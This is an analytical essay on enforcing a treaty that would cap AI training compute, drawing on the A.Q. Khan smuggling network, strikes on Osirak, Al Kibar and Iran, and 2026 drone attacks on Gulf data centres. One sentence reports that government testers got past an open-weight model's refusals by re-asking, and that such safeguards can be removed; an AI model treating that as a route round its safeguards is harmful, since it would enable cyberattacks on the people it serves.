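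Developers cannot recall model weights they have already published. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. A holdout that can download these models has much less need to steal closed ones.

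A holdout also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, few enough to watch. But a single researcher can memorize a method and take it across a border. If that method were worth two years of algorithmic progress, a thousand chips would do the work of about nine thousand. Chip factories are harder to copy this way because running them takes the experience of many people and machines that a holdout cannot buy. Denying expertise would therefore probably work better for manufacturing than for algorithms.

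### Why MIRI set its limits where it did

MIRI would limit the number of operations used in training because inspectors can count them, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities in advance. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations. That is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with 2025 methods, which leaves some room for those methods to improve. The cap on further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23, because those models start out more capable.

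The monitoring line is set at 10^22 because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. Runs above it also need approval, and by monitoring them inspectors could tell whether someone was still improving the methods despite the research ban.

Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility. Few individuals own that many, and a smaller cluster takes too long to reach the cap. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at full speed. Scher and colleagues assume that it manages half of that in training, which they call realistic but optimistic, so 16 chips would do about 1.6 × 10^16 a second:

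10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

The table extends their assumption to larger clusters and sets it beside their judgement of how easily governments could find them.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 (monitored) | Time to 10^23 (cap for existing models) | Time to 10^24 (cap for new models) | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years | Very difficult |
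| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Fairly easy |

These times are for one run that works the first time, with the data ready and no breakdowns. A real project would also need chips for experiments. Clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because governments might not find them and they could pass the cap within weeks or months. They would cost roughly $3 million to $30 million at 2025 prices. The 16-chip limit also gives less protection against someone who starts from a downloaded model, since a 16-chip cluster could reach the cap for existing models in ten weeks.

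If better methods cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third each year, the 16-chip limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. It would be about five H100s after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after two and a half. Monitoring would then have to cover consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. If the research ban slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the limit would take almost seven years to fall that far.

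The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree.

Delay makes all of this harder. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a treaty delayed by two years might have to track down new chips with about six times as much computing power each quarter.

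### How long denial could hold

Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. For illustration, suppose it would take 5 × 10^28 operations with 2025 methods, a hundred times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Suppose also that a holdout would spend a year on the training run.

A small state that hid 1,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, 1,600 times fewer than it would need. If methods improved threefold a year, it would close this gap in just under seven years. At 1.5-fold a year it would take about 18, and the state would have to replace its chips several times, because they typically last a few years. Denial could plausibly hold against such a state for a decade or more if the main suppliers stayed united and the research ban mostly worked. It would fail much sooner if the state could steal a nearly finished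 system.

A middle power might already have 100,000 H100-equivalents when it refused to sign, perhaps by seizing data centres that American companies had built there. That would be a sixteenth of the computing power it needed. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, they would close the gap in two and a half years, while the chips still worked. At 1.5 times a year, closing it would take almost seven years, and most of the chips would have failed by then. The country would have little hope of making replacements itself. Denial might therefore last a couple of years or indefinitely, depending mostly on whether the research ban worked. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled today's chips and supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence.

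China's two million or so H100-equivalents could do about 6 × 10^28 operations in a year, which is enough in this example. Using them all for one run would shut down almost everything else Chinese companies do with AI. If the government diverted only a tenth of them, threefold annual progress would make up the difference in about two years. If superintelligence needed ten times as much computation as assumed here, each kind of holdout would need about two more years.

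Chip controls can slow China and may help the United States stay ahead, but they probably cannot delay a determined Chinese effort to build superintelligence by more than a few years. A treaty that relies on denial therefore needs China as a member, because China could build superintelligence itself and could supply other holdouts.

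## The A.Q. Khan network and what a tolerated holdout can pass on

Keeping technology from one holdout is of little use if another holdout will sell it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya between 1987 and 2003. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so it had made no promise under it to withhold the technology. All three buyers were parties to the treaty at the time.

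### From buyer to seller

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, and a bomb needs the rarer uranium-235 in high concentration. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine adds so little that a plant passes the gas through thousands of them.

Khan learned enrichment technology while working for the European company URENCO in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971 had affected him deeply, according to openDemocracy, and he stole the designs and went home. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) recounts a 1979 Washington Post report that he also took lists of subcontractors. Khan soon ran the secret plant at Kahuta, and later claimed that it was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982.

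Mian was reviewing a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), by the dossier's editor, describes how Khan and other nuclear smugglers bought what they needed. Pakistan's agents paid up to 50 percent above the market price, and its embassies sent material home in diplomatic bags. When exporters restricted complete units, Pakistan ordered components or unfinished parts, or bought one sample and the machine tools to copy it. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments complied with whatever export controls were in force.

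Khan could use the same contacts to sell. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein list his motives as money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls. His associates abroad also wanted more business.

### What the customers received

Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, according to openDemocracy. In the mid-1990s the network sent Iran 500 P-1 centrifuges, Pakistan's first type, some of them retired from Pakistan's own programme. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that these 500 could make only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, but Iran now had machines to study as well as designs.

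In late 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Khan offered it centrifuges and a bomb design. Iraqi officials feared an American sting and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors that they had received nothing. North Korea appears to have received centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. The network also offered help to Syria and to Egypt, which is believed to have refused. Laufer (2005) cautions in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that nobody knows the full extent of the trade.

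Libya was the most ambitious buyer, and its purchases, described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), are the best documented. Khan first offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, thirteen months after Reagan had told General Zia that he would not accept Pakistan passing on nuclear technology. Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use it. It bought designs and some parts in 1991, but a Security Council embargo interrupted the deal the next year. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and Iranian scientists later said they had received some of it.

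Libya resumed contact with the Khan network in 1995 and had one P-1 centrifuge working by October 2000. It then placed an order that grew to 10,000 of the faster P-2 machines, enough to enrich uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. Each P-2 has about a hundred different components, so the order came to around a million parts. Suppliers in thirteen countries were involved, including Germany, Japan, Switzerland and South Africa, and all of those countries except Pakistan belonged to the NPT. Workshops sent parts to Dubai with false paperwork, and the network repackaged them for Libya.

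In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya, an NPT member, documents on how to design and build a warhead. Albright and Hinderstein trace them to lectures that Chinese weapons experts apparently gave to Pakistanis in the early 1980s, when China, like Pakistan, had not joined the treaty.

### How it ended

In October 2003 Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying them to Libya. On 19 December Libya disclosed its secret programme and gave it up. IAEA inspectors found that Libya had never received the rotating parts of the P-2 centrifuge and had not enriched any uranium. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya might have finished its centrifuge plant in four or five more years.

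Libya left gaps in its account even while cooperating. Crail explains in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that Libya first dated its dealings with Khan to 1995, and that the IAEA learned otherwise only after talking to members of the network.

In early 2004 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, phoned Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to warn him that Washington would go public about Khan's network within weeks. Pakistan then detained Khan, who confessed on television on 4 February. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary 2004) quotes him as saying that he had initiated the sales himself, in good faith but through "errors of judgment". Pakistan pardoned him conditionally and held him under house arrest. The Security Council soon passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports.

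Fitzpatrick said that by 2007 only a few of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to Khan were in prison. According to its publisher, Simon & Schuster, David Albright's later book *Peddling Peril* presents Khan as one member of a much larger group, some of whom carried on after his arrest.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Western governments had warnings. Newspapers had named Khan in 1979, and by the early 1990s intelligence agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme. Albright and Hinderstein say little was done about it. American intelligence had penetrated at least part of the network by 2000, but Libya still received the warhead documents before the BBC China was seized.

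Mian blames Washington for caring less about Pakistan's bomb than about confronting the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. This is a good explanation for the 1980s, when Khan made his first offer to Libya and his first sale to Iran, but not for the 1990s, when American sanctions were back in force and the network grew. By then Washington had already withdrawn the aid it might have used as leverage.

After September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan again. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the administration appeared to have largely accepted Pakistan's refusal to let American intelligence officers question Khan.

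Khan's trade also depended on companies in countries that had joined the treaty, and better enforcement there could have stopped much of it whatever Pakistan did. The dossier blamed weak export controls and the attitude of Western firms, many of which reasoned that a competitor would make the sale if they did not.

### What Pakistan's government knew

Khan cleared his government in his confession, but many experts doubted him. Fitzpatrick describes a range of official involvement, from Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme, which the state authorised and paid for, to his sales to Libya, which were almost entirely private. Mian suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask what Khan was doing, so that they could deny knowledge if Washington confronted them.

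According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology*, the journalist Simon Henderson published details in 2009 of a letter that Khan had allegedly written to his wife in 2003. The letter accused the government of direct involvement in sales to Iran and North Korea, contradicting Khan's 2004 confession. Khan had a motive to share the blame, but he also had a motive to confess falsely in 2004, when he was in custody and hoping for a pardon.

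Someone had to remove the centrifuges retired from Pakistan's programme from a guarded weapons complex and ship them to Iran, and it is difficult to believe that no official noticed. The government could more easily have missed Libya's P-2 parts, most of which came from workshops abroad. Pakistan has not let outsiders interview Khan, which makes it hard to settle whether officials knew.

Whether Pakistan's government approved Khan's sales affects how much blame Pakistan deserves, but it matters less for treaty design. The technology reaches the buyer whether a government approves a sale or gives a scientist enough freedom to make it without permission.

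### The delayed price of tolerance

Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium in centrifuges without the network. If they are right, a theft in the Netherlands in the 1970s led to the plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Fitzpatrick argues that Khan's sales to North Korea did their damage by wrecking the 1994 agreement with Washington, after which the country resumed its plutonium programme. The officials who waived sanctions on Pakistan in 1981 could hardly have taken either outcome into account.

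Tolerance was only one cause of Khan's network. Khan had the designs and the suppliers before Washington made its bargain with Pakistan, and sanctions in the 1990s did not stop him. But in the 1980s the United States had leverage over Pakistan and a stated condition that it not pass on the technology, and Washington put the war in Afghanistan first. India and Israel are not known to have run anything like Khan's business, but a regime that tolerates several holdouts is still at risk from the least careful of them.

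### Files instead of centrifuges

The IAEA noted in 2008 that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. This matters more for AI than for centrifuges because an AI model is itself an electronic file. Libya had a foreign centrifuge expert for about a decade, until 1992, and never got a machine working in that time, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights gets a system that already works.

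The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 (闫, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). At one byte per parameter, a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer the file in a little over six hours. Libya's million parts were still arriving three years after it began ordering them, and one shipload could be enough to expose the whole operation.

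A holdout could publish such a file openly, without a smuggling network. Leading open-weight models are also now close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first public closed model to reach a given score on a general index and the release of weights for an open model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By 3 December, 29 days later, no open-weight model had scored higher, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Labs may have had equally good private models earlier, so the true gap could be longer.

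The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British government's AI testing body, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

| Open-weight model | Developer | What the test measured | Lag behind closed models | Source |
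|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | General ability | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | General ability | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures could change. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Even nine months is short compared with the sixteen years between Khan's first sale to Iran and the seizure of the BBC China.

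The models can already do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Developers of closed models can monitor and ban customers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses that control, and anyone can remove the remaining safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

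AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. The same models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

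At present these releases come from companies in China and the United States, not from rogue states, and many people welcome them. Khan had to hide his sales, but a holdout that published a model could say it was helping poorer countries, as Chinese state media already do. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

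If the United States and China both joined a treaty and stopped their companies from publishing powerful models, fewer new ones would appear. A holdout could still publish its own models and keep hosting older ones that members had taken down. Under a strict cap on training, its new models might eventually be better than any that members were allowed to build. Companies and criminals inside member states could download the holdout's models, much as Khan's customers used a non-member's technology to get around promises they had made.

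### Selling access and hosting laboratories

A holdout could also keep its model private and sell access to it. This would be easier to control than publication, because the holdout could refuse customers or cut them off, and its chip supply would limit how many it could serve. Members could open accounts to test what the service would do, and press the holdout to screen its users. A holdout that wanted the income might agree, though it might also secretly sell to a friendly government.

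Hosting foreign laboratories is closer to how Khan's network operated. The network used a Malaysian company whose owners seemed unaware of what they were making, in a country with weak export controls. States have also hired foreign experts directly. Fitzpatrick mentions that South Africa secretly hired about 25 American reactor operators and technicians in the early 1980s, without the permission American law required.

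An AI laboratory that moved to a holdout would need less equipment than a centrifuge plant if it worked mainly on better training methods. A treaty could make it hard for such a laboratory to rent large clusters in member states, but the treaty would still need to keep researchers from leaving. Besides the threat of arrest, MIRI proposes interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. MIRI also proposes discouraging people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the United States already does for some government scientists. These measures would work better against a company that moved its whole team than against one researcher who changed jobs.

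### Chips to run the copies, and nothing to seize

Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need at least 35 H100s just to hold its weights. They would cost about $1.1 million at the 2025 price, which a criminal group could afford but most individuals could not. That many chips would also exceed MIRI's limit of 16, so anyone running the model on their own chips in a member state would have to use a declared facility or break the rules.

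Chips matter even more for running many copies of a model. A thousand copies of Kimi K3 would need 35,000 H100s, which few buyers could obtain if treaty members controlled the supply. Publishing a model could therefore give many people a tool for cyberattacks without giving them the means to automate AI research on a large scale. Withholding chips would still become less effective as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before.

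Publishing an AI model would also be harder to reverse than Khan's sales to Libya. The United States and Britain dismantled and removed Libya's equipment in 2004. IAEA inspectors reconstructed much of its history from shipping records and payments, and matched traces of enriched uranium to parts from Pakistan. If a holdout published a model, there would be no factory or shipment to seize, and sanctions could not recall the copies.

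However, everyone would know about a public release the same day and could test the model, so a promise not to publish would be fairly easy to check, unlike Zia's promise not to pass on nuclear technology. Secretly giving the same file to one foreign government would be much harder to detect than Khan's shipments were, and the first sign of it might be the recipient using the model.

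## Whether attacks on weapons programmes and data centres work

When export controls fail, a government can still try to destroy what a rival has built. MIRI's agreement keeps this as a last resort, and MAIM relies on the threat of it. Nearly all the experience of such attacks comes from nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveyed the cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and found such attacks relatively rare. He and the political scientist Sarah Kreps have argued that a state is most likely to attack, or consider it, when it has fought the other state before, when the other state is highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverge. If AI followed that pattern, governments would strike their enemies' projects, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to go out of control.

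### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel had tried diplomatic pressure first, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on whether the raid could be a model for later ones. The reactor had not yet started operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it.

Scholars disagree about whether the attack on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme. Until then, Iraq's nuclear work had drifted without steady political backing for a bomb, according to a summary of her research in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was also poorly designed for a weapons programme. Other sceptics add that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if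 it had caught Iraq making plutonium illegally.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the complex where the reactor had stood, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. By 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning bomb material into a weapon. The raid also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and the secret programme was grossly inefficient, so Braut-Hegghammer does not call the raid a plain failure. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the raid.

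Saddam was already at war with Iran and might have ordered a bomb even without the raid, in which case he would have had a reactor to help him. But inspectors had access to Osirak and French technicians worked there, whereas the secret programme had neither. That programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the 1991 war and had to let inspectors dismantle what they found. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

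### Al Kibar and Stuxnet

Israel's second raid on a reactor went better. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, which the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. American officials said North Korea had helped to build it. Syria denied both claims, cleared the site and is not known to have tried to build another reactor. It also did not retaliate, which was easier because Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years.

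Syria had one reactor, depended on foreign help, and could not easily have built another. Those conditions are unusual, and Israelis who have studied the raids do not treat them as a model for other cases. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, warns that a strike can provoke anything from missile fire to all-out war. It adds that waiting sometimes produces a better solution, such as a change of regime or an agreement like Libya's.

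The Stuxnet computer worm was a cheaper kind of attack. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Outside experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. Iran removed about a thousand damaged machines around the start of 2010, but its output of enriched uranium still rose that year. The worm then spread to computers around the world, and security researchers published analyses of how it worked.

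Stuxnet did not start a war, partly because Iran's engineers did not know for a long time that anyone was attacking them. Sabotage that looks like accidental failure may cause more delay, because the victim does not know what to fix, but it cannot deter anyone until the victim realises it was deliberate.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day and continued for twelve days, and on 22 June the United States hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran's missiles killed 31 people in Israel, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. By the IAEA's count, the attacks affected seven of Iran's 22 declared facilities that held nuclear material, along with an unfinished reactor. They did not affect thirteen other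 declared facilities.

Officials disagreed about the results within days. RTÉ described an early American intelligence report which found that the bombs had sealed some entrances without destroying the underground buildings. Press accounts of the report put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. President Trump insisted that the sites were "totally destroyed" (Fortune, 2025), and the CIA's director said that newer intelligence showed much worse damage. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 25, 2025* (2025) cited an American weapons expert who thought the attacks had probably destroyed 20,000 centrifuges.

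These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Iran could lose most of its centrifuges and still be fairly close to a bomb. According to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, American agencies estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a weapon in about three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added roughly half a year to the time Iran would need after deciding to build a weapon, which it may never do. American intelligence and the IAEA both say that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003.

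The delay was short because the uranium apparently survived. When the war began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, that is enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. Early American reporting suggested that Iran had moved much of its stockpile before the strikes. But the IAEA still believed in November 2025 that the material had not left the bombed sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. The agency had to rely on satellite pictures, which in early 2026 showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

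Iran responded to the attacks by shutting inspectors out. In July 2025 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, though Iran stayed in the NPT. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the IAEA's board demanded an account of its uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that, according to Iranian officials, the country has stopped enriching because of the damage. That would be an achievement for the attackers, but inspectors can't confirm it, and they don't know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is.

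On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, with much wider aims. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and targeted its missiles, navy and arms industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that human rights monitors have documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran. Iran's near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a global energy shock. The nuclear damage was modest in comparison. The IAEA saw damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Ynet reported that after two months of war, American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst who worked on Iran, told Ynet that the uranium was probably in deep sites that American bombs cannot reach. American officials were considering ground raids to retrieve it.

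Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and this may have done more than the estimates show. David Albright thinks the killings make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He said that "knowledge can't be bombed" but that practical know-how can be destroyed.

A truce in April and an interim deal in June stopped the heaviest fighting. The deal had expired by 20 August, when *The Iran peace deal expires* (MacCammon, 2026) described a standoff over the strait. On 4 December the American blockade of Iranian ports was still in force, tankers were still being attacked, and Trump was saying it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that inspectors had still not returned to any of the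 sites bombed in 2025. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the power plant at Bushehr.

Supporters of the strikes on Iran can fairly point out that it has no bomb, but it had none before the strikes either, and inspectors then knew how much uranium it had and where. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* had accepted that a limited strike may halt a programme for a time, but warned that striking a technically advanced state can drive the work underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the June 2025 strike as a success, but eight months later the United States went to war again, partly over the same programme.

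### Why nobody stopped India, Pakistan or Israel by force

No government has successfully struck the nuclear programme of any of the three holdouts, though several considered it. Egyptian aircraft flew over Israel's reactor at Dimona shortly before the 1967 war, and Iraq fired missiles towards it in 1991 and missed. Indian planners considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but they had to expect Pakistan to hit Indian reactors in return, possibly spreading radiation over Indian cities. In December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they still exchange lists of them every January. India had little to fear from a strike, because Pakistan was too weak to stop India's programme and the stronger powers did not want a war over it.

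Ties to the United States also helped protect Israel and Pakistan. Washington had decided to live with Israel's programme and needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, so an attacker would have had to defy the United States as well as the target. Iraq and Syria had no patron willing to protect their reactors in that way.

The threat of retaliation can deter an attack even before the target has a bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's reactor site at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, largely because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Once a state has nuclear weapons, a strike is more or less ruled out, and four of the possible holdouts from an AI treaty already have them.

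### The data-centre attacks of 2026

Until 2026, attacks on data centres were mostly cyberattacks. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and knocked out banking apps across the region, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Another drone struck near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. In April a further disruption took its whole Bahrain cloud region offline, and in July Iran attacked there again. The United States hit an Iranian data centre in response, and by August the two countries had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

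Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres did lasting damage. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that in mid-September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

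Iran published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it meant to strike, and justified the July attack by saying that Amazon's cloud served American military intelligence. It did not say it was trying to stop anyone from developing AI. Its claim about Amazon had some basis, since Amazon holds part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Press reports cited by Responsible Statecraft also said that the American military had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's infrastructure, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. Iran also wanted to hurt the Gulf economies. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in Russia and Ukraine as well, but those countries are not fighting over who trains the most powerful model. No government has yet announced that it bombed a data centre to prevent a training run.

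The attacks are good evidence that data centres are fragile. An insurer told CNN that they are basically giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that little can protect them from drones and bombs. Iran, with limited means and under heavy bombardment itself, put some of the world's best-funded data centres out of action for more than six months. This weakens the objection that nobody could carry out MAIM's threats, at least against a site within range of cheap drones. It does not show that an attacker could find and hit a secret project deep inside China or the United States.

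The attacks are much weaker evidence that bombing can halt a state's AI project. Amazon's customers moved to other data centres, and a government that expected an attack could prepare to do the same. It might also build data centres underground, which the Emirates are considering, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, but drone attacks give every government a reason to refuse, including those with nothing to hide.

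### Reactors and data centres as targets

A large data centre is at least as easy to find as a reactor, but its purpose is harder to establish. Inspectors can identify a weapons programme from uranium traces on a wipe, but a forbidden training run leaves no comparable trace. An attacker who guessed wrong could shut down hospitals and payment systems while the real project kept running.

The main obstacle to rebuilding a bombed data centre would be replacing the chips, since developers can put up the building in four to twelve months, by Finke's figures. A holdout that could still import chips might recover within a year or so, but one cut off by suppliers might never replace what it lost, so bombing does the most lasting damage where chip supplies are already effectively blocked.

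A holdout would not have to gather its chips in declared sites, as treaty members would. It could spread them out, and the more it lost in one strike, the more reason it would have to do so with the rest. The effect of losing chips can be roughly translated into time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year, and a fraction *f* of the chips survives, the time needed to make up the loss is:

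years = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*)

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if methods improve threefold a year | Delay if methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

The table assumes that the holdout gets no new chips and that its surviving chips keep working. It probably understates the delay for a state that makes its own discoveries, since researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. It overstates the delay for a state that can copy other people's methods or download their models.

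Even the losses in the bottom row would not keep a state under MIRI's cap on training. If a middle power had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and lost 99 percent of them, the remaining thousand could still train a model at the cap in about 12 days. A strike could do much more to slow a project that needed thousands of times as much computation, as superintelligence might.

A trained model is almost impossible to destroy by bombing. Iran's surviving uranium weighs hundreds of kilograms and may be stuck in a tunnel that outsiders can watch by satellite, but a holdout could keep copies of its model's weights in an embassy, a bank vault or an ally's data centre. An attack during training would destroy the holdout's chips and any progress since it last saved the model. After training, an attack could only limit how many copies the holdout could run.

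An attacker would therefore want to strike early, before the dangerous model existed, when governments would have the weakest evidence and the least support in international law.

### Whether the law would allow it

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Apart from force authorised by the Security Council, the main exception is the right of self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a narrow right to act first when an attack is about to happen. The classic test, from an American complaint about the 1837 British raid on the steamboat *Caroline*, requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A preventive strike, against a capability that a rival might gain later, fails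 this test almost by definition.

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the closest precedent for attacking an AI project. Israel argued that the reactor would produce bombs for use against it, and that it had to strike before the reactor started because a later attack would have spread radiation over Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously rejected this argument in Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, since Iraq had joined the NPT and Israel had not. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel has not put its Dimona facility under safeguards.

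The IAEA's member states went further in later resolutions, declaring that any armed attack or threat against nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the principles of the UN Charter. The agency's director general quoted these resolutions on the day Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Data centres have no comparable protection.

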